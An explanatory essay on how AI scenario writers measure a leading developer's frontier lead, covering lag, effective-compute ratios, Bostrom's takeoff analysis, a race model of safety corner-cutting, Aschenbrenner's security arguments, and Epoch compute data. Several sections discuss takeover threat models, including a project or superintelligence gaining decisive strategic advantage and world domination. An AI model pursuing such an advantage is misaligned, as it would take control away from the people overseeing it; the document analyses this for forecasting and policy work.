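# How AI futures scenarios measure the leading developer's lead, and how the measures have held up

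## What a frontier lead is and four ways to measure it

The AI frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given date. The best-known companies building them include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them. A frontier lead is the distance between the most advanced developer and a named follower. The size of the lead depends on the follower. The leader may be weeks ahead of the next American company, months ahead of the best Chinese one, and further ahead of the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

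A scenario about advanced AI is a detailed story of how the technology might develop over some years, which governments and researchers use to test their plans. Anyone who writes one has to decide how far ahead the leading developer is. Some authors state the lead in months, some give it as a ratio of computing power or a gap in test scores, and many describe it only with adjectives.

### Why the size matters

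Suppose AI systems come to do most of the research that produces better AI systems. The developer with the best systems then improves fastest, and a modest lead can become one that nobody closes. Whether it does depends on how the lead compares with the length of the process. If going from human-level research to something far beyond it takes a year, a rival two months behind goes through nearly all of the process alongside the leader, while a rival fourteen months behind starts after the leader has finished. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, includes a future of this kind. In that scenario, "Take-Off", the United States leads, China follows, and even a small capability lead could leave the other side "blind and defenceless" against cyberattack. The report does not quantify "small".

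A lead also determines how long a developer can stop training to fix a safety problem before a follower catches up. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, made a "clear front-runner" one of the nine factors behind its AI scenarios. It argued that a large lead would give the leader more time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to share their developer's goals) and make it easier for governments to step in. To use its lead this way, the leader needs to know, before it pauses, how many months ahead it is.

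The lead also affects how dangerous abilities spread. If a company's model can find security holes in widely used software, the lag of open-weight models behind it is roughly the time defenders have before anybody can run such a model without the company's safeguards. In one story from GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), an earlier set that the office drafted in 2023, open-source developers get ahead of the big companies. Joined by people who have left those companies, they combine several narrow systems into highly autonomous agents and release them. The big companies catch up quickly, but bad actors already have the tools by then, and "a lag of a few weeks is enough for big impacts to unfold".

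### Four measures

**Lag in months** is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Centre's five scenarios, puts European developers 12–18 months behind the frontier in a future that a few American companies dominate. In another of the scenarios, a company makes a breakthrough, rivals hire away its researchers and learn its methods, and four months later an open-weight developer has a comparable model. This is an example of spillover, which is any route by which the leader's advances reach followers. Other routes include publication, theft and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

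**Effective compute** is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the leader has three times as many chips as the follower, and its algorithms need half as many operations to reach the same result, its lead in effective compute is 3 × 2, or sixfold. Separating chips from algorithms is useful because only algorithms can leak. A follower that learned all of the leader's methods would cut the ratio from six to three, but would still have a third of the chips.

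The easiest measure to obtain is the **score gap**, the difference between the leader's and the follower's test scores on the same date. It only requires running both models. If one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and the other answers 70, the gap is ten points. But a point doesn't always represent the same difference in ability. As both scores approach 100, the gap shrinks towards zero, even if the models still differ greatly on harder work.

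The **release gap** is the difference between the best model a developer has internally and the best one it has made public. In "Take-Off", the US government gets the leading systems first. Its allies in Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that includes the UK, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more, so ordinary users are about six months behind the frontier. Özcan and colleagues imagine a commercial version, in which companies use models without safety restrictions to speed up their own research and sell the public noticeably weaker ones.

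A release gap compares a developer with itself rather than with a rival, but it distorts the other measures. For example, a leader might finish a model and hold it back for four months, while a follower releases every model immediately. If the follower publishes an equally good model three months after the leader's release, outsiders see a lag of three months, but the true lag is seven.

### Two readings of one chart

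Lag and score gap are both distances on a chart that plots each developer's capability over time as a rising line. The score gap is the vertical distance between two lines on a given date, and the lag is the horizontal distance between them at a given level of capability.

When two developers' scores rise along straight, parallel lines, the score gap equals the lag multiplied by the rate of progress. If both gain 12 points a year and the follower is six months behind, the gap is 6 points. If both speed up to 24 points a year and the follower stays six months behind, the gap is 12 points. A commentator measuring in points could then correctly report that the lead had doubled, while one measuring in months could correctly report that it hadn't changed.

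The horizontal reading gives two different figures when the developers move at different speeds. Suppose the leader is at 110 points today and the follower is at 100. The leader has been gaining 12 points a year, so it passed 100 ten months ago. The follower is gaining 24 a year, so it will reach 110 in five months. A leader considering a pause would need the five-month figure, which is a forecast, rather than the ten-month figure, which comes from past scores.

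### Converting months into a ratio

Months of lag and ratios of effective compute convert into each other once the growth rate is known. Let effective compute grow by a factor g each year. A follower that is m months behind on the same path has today what the leader had m/12 of a year ago, and in that time the leader's effective compute has grown by g^(m/12). So

ratio = g^(m/12), and, the other way round, m = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(g).

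If g = 10, for example because computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms become two and a half times as efficient, a six-month lag is a ratio of 10^(6/12), or about 3.2. When the growth rate changes, a fixed lag gives a different ratio, and a fixed ratio gives a different lag. The growth rates here are illustrative.

| Yearly growth factor g | Ratio, if the lag stays at 6 months | Lag, if the ratio stays at about 3.2 |
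|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 12.6 months |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6 months |
| 30 | 5.5 | 4.1 months |
| 100 | 10 | 3 months |

The two columns agree only in the row for g = 10. This matters a great deal for scenarios in which AI speeds up AI research, where growth is expected to accelerate, often through a research speed multiplier (the factor by which AI help quickens a developer's algorithmic progress). If g rises from 10 to 100, an author who holds the lag at six months lets the leader's advantage in effective compute grow from 3.2-fold to tenfold, while an author who holds the ratio at 3.2 halves the time the leader could pause before being caught. Either might write that the leader "keeps its lead", but their scenarios would differ on whether a safety pause is possible.

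The same formula can express the effect of a leak in months. At g = 10, the sixfold ratio from the earlier example corresponds to a lag of about 9.3 months. If the follower obtains all the leader's algorithms and the ratio drops to three, the lag falls to 5.7 months.

All this assumes that both developers follow the same path at the same steady rate, and often they won't. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold in a year and the follower's only fivefold, a ratio of 3.2 becomes 6.3 by the end of the year. Growth models of automated research try to predict when the two rates will diverge and in which direction. All this also assumes that effective compute tracks capability closely enough for a ratio to be informative about what the models can do.

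### Leads stated only in words

Many scenario sets give none of these numbers. For its 2023 set, for example, GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, one of which covers ownership, access and constraints. It scores each scenario on this uncertainty from 1 to 5. At the "controlled" end, large technology companies own the models and sell access to them, and each model needs heavy investment and a lot of computing power. At the "open" end, start-ups and open-source developers flourish, and models run locally on less computing power.

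That score combines the size of the lead with market structure and the cost of chips, so the lead can't be worked out from it. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI Disappoints" both score 1, although the gap between closed and open models is wide in the first and closing in the second. In the first, one company has a system that it calls artificial general intelligence, its big competitors are probably "close behind", and open-source developers are "nowhere near". In the second, technical setbacks at the big companies leave room for open-source developers to catch up.

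The adjectives are no easier to test. "Close behind" fits a lag of three weeks and arguably one of a year, so a measured lag of four months would neither support nor contradict the scenario. GO-Science has a fair answer, which is that its scenarios are tools for testing policy, not predictions. An official drafting a competition law may only need to imagine that a few firms hold the frontier. But the 2026 edition also invites officials to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would have to measure, and adjectives don't help them answer those questions.

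The newer edition does better in places, giving figures that data could contradict once someone has settled which abilities to compare. In its "Transformation Economy" scenario, open-weight systems are around 18 months behind the frontier, and in "Take-Off" the delay for the public is six months. But it describes the American lead over China only in words, as "narrow" in "Slow Burn" and with China again "close behind" in "Take-Off". This vagueness is odd because the arms race in "Take-Off" is over that lead.

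*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, describes eight scenarios, four with centralized development by one actor and four with decentralized development by several. Within each group, the United States gains, its adversaries gain, neither does, or development halts. These categories show who is at the front but don't measure how far ahead they are. In "The New '90s", for example, centralized development favours the United States, with "other actors trailing behind", as RAND put it in a newsletter. That description would fit a lead of one month or three years.

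The Centre for Future Generations came closer to a measurement. Two of its nine yes-or-no factors set a threshold in time. The American margin over China is "narrow" if the leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and a "clear front-runner" exists if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. These thresholds could be checked against the record. They are crude, though, because they group a one-month lead with an eleven-month lead but separate eleven months from thirteen.

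The Centre also misstates its own definition when it explains why it excluded combinations with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American margin. It describes the narrow margin as the United States being *at least* a year ahead. Under that wording the two conditions are compatible, since an American developer a year ahead of everyone is a year ahead of China. They conflict only under the original wording, "less than 1 year ahead", and only if the front-runner is American. If the front-runner is Chinese, the best American developer is behind, which also counts as "less than 1 year ahead".

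Özcan and colleagues place the finished scenarios on a chart of speed against concentration and concede that its axes are "not precisely defined". Another of the Centre's factors has a firmer definition, which counts open-weight models as powerful once the public can download one trained with more than 10^27 operations. This threshold counts only physical compute, and better algorithms would let a smaller model do as much, but an outsider can estimate a training run's compute and see which side of the threshold a model falls on. The one-year thresholds don't specify a comparable measure of capability. A developer might be fourteen months ahead at writing software and five months ahead in biology, and nobody could tell from the definition whether it was a clear front-runner.

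## Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014): the lead compared with the length of takeoff

Whether a lead becomes permanent depends on how it compares with the length of the transition to far more capable AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this comparison to assess whether a single AI project could end up in control of the world. He said such a project would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other strengths sufficient for "complete world domination".

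Bostrom defines takeoff as starting when a machine reaches the general ability of a representative human adult and ending at strong superintelligence, when a machine vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect. The crossover comes between the two, and after it the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He thought explosive growth was especially likely just after the crossover, because each improvement then makes the system better at finding the next one.

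### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

Bostrom argued that if a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through it at the same time. All would gain enormously, but none would be far enough ahead to dominate. He thought a takeoff of months or years could have either outcome.

This reasoning depends on the ratio of the follower's lag to the length of takeoff, although Bostrom didn't write it out. If the ratio is 1 or more, the leader finishes takeoff by the time the follower starts. With a lag of six months, the ratio is 13 for a takeoff of two weeks and 1/40 for a takeoff of twenty years.

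When the lead is shorter than the takeoff (a ratio below 1), the two takeoffs overlap, but the leader may still win outright. Bostrom imagined a twelve-month takeoff and a leader six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover only in month 15. For three months the leader has a superintelligence while the follower's system still depends mostly on human researchers.

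In this example, any lead over three months has the same result as a one-year lead. The leader reaches the crossover in month 9 and finishes takeoff by month 12, so a follower more than three months behind reaches the crossover after the leader has finished. The lead should therefore be compared with the time from the crossover to the end of takeoff, which can be much shorter than the whole takeoff. Requiring a one-year lead because takeoff lasts a year would set the threshold four times too high.

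### Lags in earlier technology races

To find out what lags are plausible, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important. He estimated the lags in months from various sources and called the estimates very approximate.

| Technology | First country | Nearest follower | Lag in months | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | United Kingdom, 1952 |
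| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | United Kingdom, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | United Kingdom, 1979 |

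Bostrom concluded that leads of a few months to a few years are typical. Such leads are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so the size of the lead matters most when takeoff is moderate.

The figures depend on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb can't be the time between tests in 1952 and 1953, and Bostrom's notes suggest why. The Soviet device of 1953 involved fusion reactions, but the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb, which got most of its power from fusion, came in 1955. For missiles, the definition changes who led. Bostrom counted deployed systems, which puts the United States first, but the Soviet Union carried out the first successful test in August 1957.

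The size of the lead also depends on which follower is chosen. In human spaceflight, the United States was one month behind the Soviet Union, and China was 42 years behind. Britain, the third country to have intercontinental missiles, bought them from the United States.

These races may also be a poor guide to AI, since most of them required large new physical plants. Bostrom suggested that mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison. His example was public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics discovered two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at a British government security group had secretly known them since the early 1970s, so anyone judging from published work would have named the wrong leader.

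### How followers catch up

Besides publication and espionage, Bostrom listed other ways a lead can shrink. Followers copy ideas, especially where intellectual property law is weak. Seeing that something is possible encourages others to attempt it, and fear of falling behind makes them spend more. A government may tax a successful company, seize it or break it up.

He thought an AI system might block some of these routes because it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe. But it is software, and a thief could carry it out on a portable memory device.

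Spillover doesn't necessarily get stronger as the gap widens, because a developer that is far behind may be unable to use the leader's latest methods, which rely on earlier steps it hasn't taken. Bostrom compared such a developer to a racing cyclist who drops too far back to be sheltered by the riders ahead.

He also expected a lower limit on lags, because even a rival that closely monitors the leader might need many months to switch to a better approach. In Katja Grace's online reading group on this chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), a participant called Larks questioned the claim, since a rival with access to the leader's code could run it. Another participant replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computing resources. Bostrom's limit is plausible for a follower that learns how the leader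 did something, but much less so for one that steals the finished system and has the machines to run it.

### How much safety a lead buys

A leader can also use some of its lead to take precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

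A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second best by Δ. In the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the best team wins with a safety level of

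s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e.

This follows from the second team's options. To overtake, it must cut its safety below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore better only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The second team will cut its safety to overtake if the leader's safety level s is above this threshold.

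The model doesn't measure the lead in time, but the lead can be converted into months. If complete precautions would delay a developer by ten months and the leader is four months ahead, then Δ = 0.4. With e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With e = 0.5, the safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. In the second case the leader spends eight months on precautions despite having only a four-month lead, because its rival would rather see a careful competitor succeed than win recklessly.

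The number of teams also matters. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the average gap between the top two teams is 2/3 when two compete and 1/3 when five do. Averaged over all possible draws, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 42% risk of disaster with two teams and 67% with five.

The model's most surprising result is that the risk can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same µ and e, the risk is 42% if everyone knows both capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows even its own. Teams that don't know their capabilities would improve their odds only slightly by cutting corners, which isn't worth the risk in this case. When teams know they are close, the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead. Publishing better measurements of the frontier lead could therefore make a close race more dangerous.

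But the model is very simple. It doesn't allow a leak to slow the leader or better research to help the second team catch up. It also puts capability and safety on the same scale, so the result depends on the exchange rate between them. In the example above, if complete precautions took forty months instead of ten, the same four-month lead would give Δ = 0.1 and, at e = 1, a 90% chance of disaster.

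### What the ratio leaves out

Dividing the lag by the length of the takeoff shows why a six-month lag can be trivial in a slow takeoff and decisive in a fast one. But this calculation assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path at the leader's speed, and there are several reasons why it might not.

The leader may sell what it builds, which could shorten its lead. Grace expected either selling or hoarding to be the obviously better choice, though she was uncertain which. She remarked that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it to seize power. Suppose that in month 9 of Bostrom's twelve-month takeoff, the leader starts selling an AI system that doubles the follower's speed. The follower then finishes its remaining six months of work before the crossover in three. It reaches the crossover in month 12, just as the leader finishes, so the leader no longer has three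 months alone. Grace also pointed out that before the crossover most improvement comes from outside the project, which suggests that the outside world is progressing at a similar speed.

Computing power can change the result in either direction. A follower that starts six months late would still finish at the same time as the leader if it had enough extra chips to complete its takeoff six months faster. One with too few chips might never finish, even if it had all the leader's methods. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) accounts for this by modelling a leading economy and a following one, with separate gaps for the quality of their technology, how intensively they deploy it and their hardware capacity. Feedback between these gaps determines whether an early lead fades or reinforces itself. On this view, a follower could match the leader's best model and still fall further behind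 because it can run fewer copies.

A follower can also overtake the leader. The Soviet Union was four years behind on the fission bomb but later launched the first satellite. The ratio takes the order of the race at the start of takeoff as given, so it doesn't account for the chance that today's follower finds the better approach.

### Whether a lead of months can be decisive

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the main objection in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group earns more by selling its invention than by hoarding it. Even a group that hoards will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technological advantage outweighs its small size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world,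 which Christiano considered conceivable but unlikely. Another participant objected that a project needn't control half the world economy to dominate. Christiano answered that after a 1,000-fold increase the project would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

The required jump is smaller for a developer with a larger starting budget. One spending 100 billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase rather than a 10,000-fold one, so the objection weakens as AI companies grow. The remaining objection is that one project's productivity may not be able to jump that far before its methods spread.

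In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead of months could be decisive even in a gradual takeoff spread over many projects. He reasoned that a thirty-year technological lead was probably decisive during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI brings similar change 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should also be decisive, and leads of that size are common.

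Kokotajlo later acknowledged in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everybody innovates ten times faster, a developer needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. If the leader produces only a small part of general progress, its lead in months shrinks automatically as progress speeds up. Growth models of automated research describe this effect in detail. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. This makes the leader's share of research as important as its lead in time.

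The United States had a monopoly on the fission bomb for 49 months and didn't take over the world. In the reading group, Joshua Fox suggested that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another participant, Lumifer, doubted this, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion. The case doesn't show whether the monopoly was decisive, because the United States may have chosen not to use its advantage. Bostrom treated having a decisive advantage and using it as separate questions, and he thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use one.

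More recent critics question whether the AI race has a finish line. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) argues that the contest between the United States and China isn't a race and isn't worth running. If that is right, no single moment completes the takeoff, so there is no takeoff length to divide the lag by. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts the Chinese lag at three to seven months and calls it effectively meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

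If that is right, differences in how fast armed forces adopt AI could outweigh the lag between models. Suppose the leader's forces need 36 months to put a new system into service and the follower's need 24. A follower that developed the system six months after the leader would then have it in service six months earlier. This argument is weaker for an AI system that finds and exploits security holes by itself, because using it would require far less retraining and new equipment.

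## Situational Awareness (2024): the lead in effective compute

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He thought AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that a lead of even a few months after that might decide a military contest with China. He mostly measured leads in multiples of effective compute, rather than in months as Bostrom had, which let him estimate how much of a lead could be lost to theft.

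### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so two OOMs are a factor of 100 and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. The unit is convenient because factors can be combined by adding their OOMs instead of multiplying. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in the series, Aschenbrenner counted OOMs from hardware and from algorithms, then considered another kind of progress that he found harder to count.

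Hardware was the easiest component to estimate. For about fifteen years, developers had increased the training compute of leading models by roughly half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Aschenbrenner concluded that OpenAI had used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute (3.5 to 4 OOMs) for GPT-4 in 2023 as for GPT-2 in 2019.

Aschenbrenner counted an algorithmic improvement that cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold as one OOM. The best evidence came from ImageNet, an image-recognition test, because researchers in that field had published their methods. The compute needed for a given ImageNet result fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch's estimate for language models was similar but less certain, partly because the leading companies had stopped publishing their efficiency gains. Aschenbrenner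 estimated that algorithms added 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, bringing the total gain in effective compute to 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

*Situational Awareness* uses "unhobbling" to mean getting more out of a model's existing abilities, for example by letting it reason step by step, use tools or work as an agent. It estimates that step-by-step reasoning improves results on maths problems by more than a tenfold increase in compute would. It treats unhobbling as about as important as hardware or algorithms, but leaves it out of the total because the gains vary from task to task. This is a serious omission in a measure of the lead, because unhobbling often takes only a small fraction of the original training compute, so a follower with few chips can copy it.

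Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by 3 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the four years after GPT-4, from hardware and algorithms combined, with a best guess of 5. At 5 OOMs, if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company could train an equivalent model in about a minute by the end of 2027. The hardware and algorithm trends add up to one OOM a year, or 4 in four years. Reaching 5 would require a training cluster costing over $100 billion, which he called plausible, though he thought one costing tens of billions was very likely.

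### What the secrets are worth

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner argued that stealing America's algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a cluster at least ten times larger. If American companies protected their secrets until they built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought might take three or four years, their advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. For comparison, he guessed that US export controls on advanced chips made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers.

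The range of 10 to 100 follows from his count. At half an OOM a year, a factor of 10 is two years of algorithmic progress and a factor of 100 is four. He expected secrecy to matter more than it had in the years before 2024, when the basic recipe for language models was public. The companies had since stopped publishing and were running out of internet text to train on. If one of them found a way to train on much less data, a rival that didn't know the method might not be able to catch up by adding chips.

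He also stated the lead in time, writing that one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, including perhaps an extra six months of alignment research during the transition to superintelligence. A lead of one to two months would leave "no room at all to get safety right".

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold advantage is a 12-month lead and a hundredfold advantage is a 24-month lead, so the secrets would provide the same lead that Aschenbrenner considered safe. The lead of one to two months that he considered dangerous is an advantage of only 1.2 to 1.5 times in effective compute.

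Once AI automates research, a given ratio of effective compute would correspond to a shorter lead in time. Aschenbrenner thought millions of AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. A decade of progress at half an OOM a year is 5 OOMs. If that took one year, the same ratio would correspond to a fifth as much time as it did before automation.

| Advantage in effective compute | Lag at 1 OOM a year | Lag at 5 OOMs a year |
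|---|---|---|
| 3× (his figure for export controls) | 5.7 months | 1.1 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| 100× | 24 months | 4.8 months |

Even the hundredfold advantage then lasts less than the six months Aschenbrenner wanted for alignment research. Kokotajlo had found the same weakness in his own 2019 argument.

Aschenbrenner thought the theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model, mattered little in 2024, because GPT-4 without the recipe behind it wouldn't have helped China much. But a thief who took the weights of an automated AI researcher could start its own takeoff at once, even from far behind. The leader would still have more chips and could run more copies, but this didn't reassure Aschenbrenner, who thought China might be able to build power plants and data centres faster than the United States.

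Aschenbrenner admitted that security would slow research, but in his units the trade looks worthwhile. If strict security slowed algorithmic progress by 10%, a company would lose 0.05 OOMs a year. After two years its effective compute would be lower by a factor of about 1.3, a small loss compared with the factor of 10 that security would protect. A single company might still refuse, because its American competitors could overtake it in those two years.

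### Known thefts and leaks

The case against Linwei Ding, which involves no model weights, shows how modest a real theft can be. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began taking files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese company was recruiting him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he took thousands of pages of confidential information. Prosecutors said it covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, including chip designs.

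In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He let the theft convictions stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

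In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities, listed in IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). One is Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded in 2023 and promoted as able to reproduce Google's infrastructure in China. The other four are investment entities. Zhisuan is not known to have built an AI model with the stolen material, and there is no known effect on the race.

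*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, 2024) also discusses two leaks of model weights, those of Meta's LLaMA and of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Neither company was the leading developer at the time, so the leaks gave the public better models to download but probably had little effect on the leader's lead.

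None of this comes close to a tenfold gain in effective compute. But courts only deal with thefts that somebody detects, and a state that had copied a company's training methods would have reason to hide it. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) reviews the essay's forecasts. One commenter on the review argued that China hadn't used a state cyberattack to steal weights or secrets, but another doubted that the evidence would have come out yet. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quoted, assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night.

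If Andreessen were right, Chinese and American developers would have the same algorithms and need about the same compute to build an equally good model. If American companies had instead kept a tenfold advantage in algorithms, Chinese developers would need ten times as much compute.

### Equal scores from unequal compute

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. These data fit neither prediction. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, was trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scored 148. Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released six and a half months earlier, was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, 86 times as many, and scored 147.

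Part of this is just the passage of time, since Moonshot could use algorithms that xAI didn't yet have. At Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year, a delay of six and a half months is worth a factor of 1.9, which leaves a factor of 46 to explain. The same correction can be applied to other pairs:

| American model | Chinese model | Months later | Compute ratio | Ratio after correcting for the delay | Chinese score minus American |
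|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 6.6 | 86 | 46 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 0.5 | 104 | 99 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 | 11 | 6.6 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 3.1 | 8 | 6.2 | +0.2 |

The two rows with Grok 4 are the least reliable. Epoch labels its compute estimates for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", and GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with a higher score and about an eighth of the compute. Either the Grok 4 estimate is much too high or xAI got far less out of its chips than OpenAI did. Either way, the 86-fold ratio mostly reflects Grok 4, not the gap between the United States and China. The last row is the most reliable, because Epoch rates its two compute estimates "likely" and "confident". Even there, the Chinese model needed only about a sixth of the compute that the delay would predict.

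That doesn't mean DeepSeek's algorithms were six times better, because training compute covers only the run that produced the model, not the experiments before it. A leader has to try many methods that fail, while a follower can skip some of them by copying what worked or by training on the leader's outputs. A model can also make up for a small training run by using more compute when it answers. Aschenbrenner noted that in the board game Hex, about 16 times more compute during play could replace a tenfold larger training run.

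The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's ranges for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 are each nearly ten points wide, so either model may be several points ahead of the other. Each range is wider than the eight-point average gap between the best open and closed models in 2026.

A more basic problem with effective compute is that nobody can observe an algorithm's efficiency directly. Analysts infer it from how much capability a developer gets per unit of compute, and they attribute whatever chips don't explain to better algorithms. If Kimi K2.5 matches Grok 4 with 1/86 of the training compute, analysts can always say that Moonshot was 86 times more efficient, which makes the two models equal in effective compute by definition. Analysts can estimate physical compute independently of capability, but the ratio of two models' physical compute is a poor guide to which is better.

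Still, the pairs don't fit well with Aschenbrenner's claim that American companies would be well ahead in algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in the summer of 2025, scored 146 after 4.8 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released 11 days later, scored 141 after 4.9 × 10^24. This is weak evidence, because the ranges overlap and OpenAI had good reason to keep its best methods out of a model that anyone could download. But with a large American advantage, gpt-oss-120b would have scored well above Qwen3-235B.

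These pairs don't show that chips are unimportant, because matching a model months after its release is easier than reaching its level first, and American companies with larger training runs have usually been first. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released three days earlier, scored 152.

Epoch AI estimates that the training runs for two American models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, used 5 × 10^26 and 6.6 × 10^25 operations respectively. Its estimates for Chinese models are 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 4 to 6 × 10^24 for recent models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. By these estimates, GPT-5's run was about 4 times as large as Qwen3-Max's and 11 times as large as that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Companies also need compute for experiments and customers, so the ratios between their total compute could be quite different.

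Policy can also change the lead. The United States has loosened its chip controls since 2024, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), another review of the essay. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A commenter on Harris's review pointed out that China's government had itself been delaying H200 imports to help its national champion, Huawei, and that Chinese spending on AI looked tiny compared with American spending.

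### How the forecasts held up

The technical forecasts have held up well. In March 2026, Harris had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's claims and Google's Gemini look for mistakes. Harris found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were running ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions, and that benchmark scores had broadly met them. But no company's revenue was above 60 billion dollars a year, while Aschenbrenner had expected 100 billion by the middle of 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also credits him with predicting that models would improve by spending much more compute on each answer, a few months before OpenAI released its first model of that kind.

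His political forecasts have held up less well. He expected the US government to bring the leading companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, and to tighten its controls on chips. As of May 2026 no such project existed, though the deadline hadn't passed.

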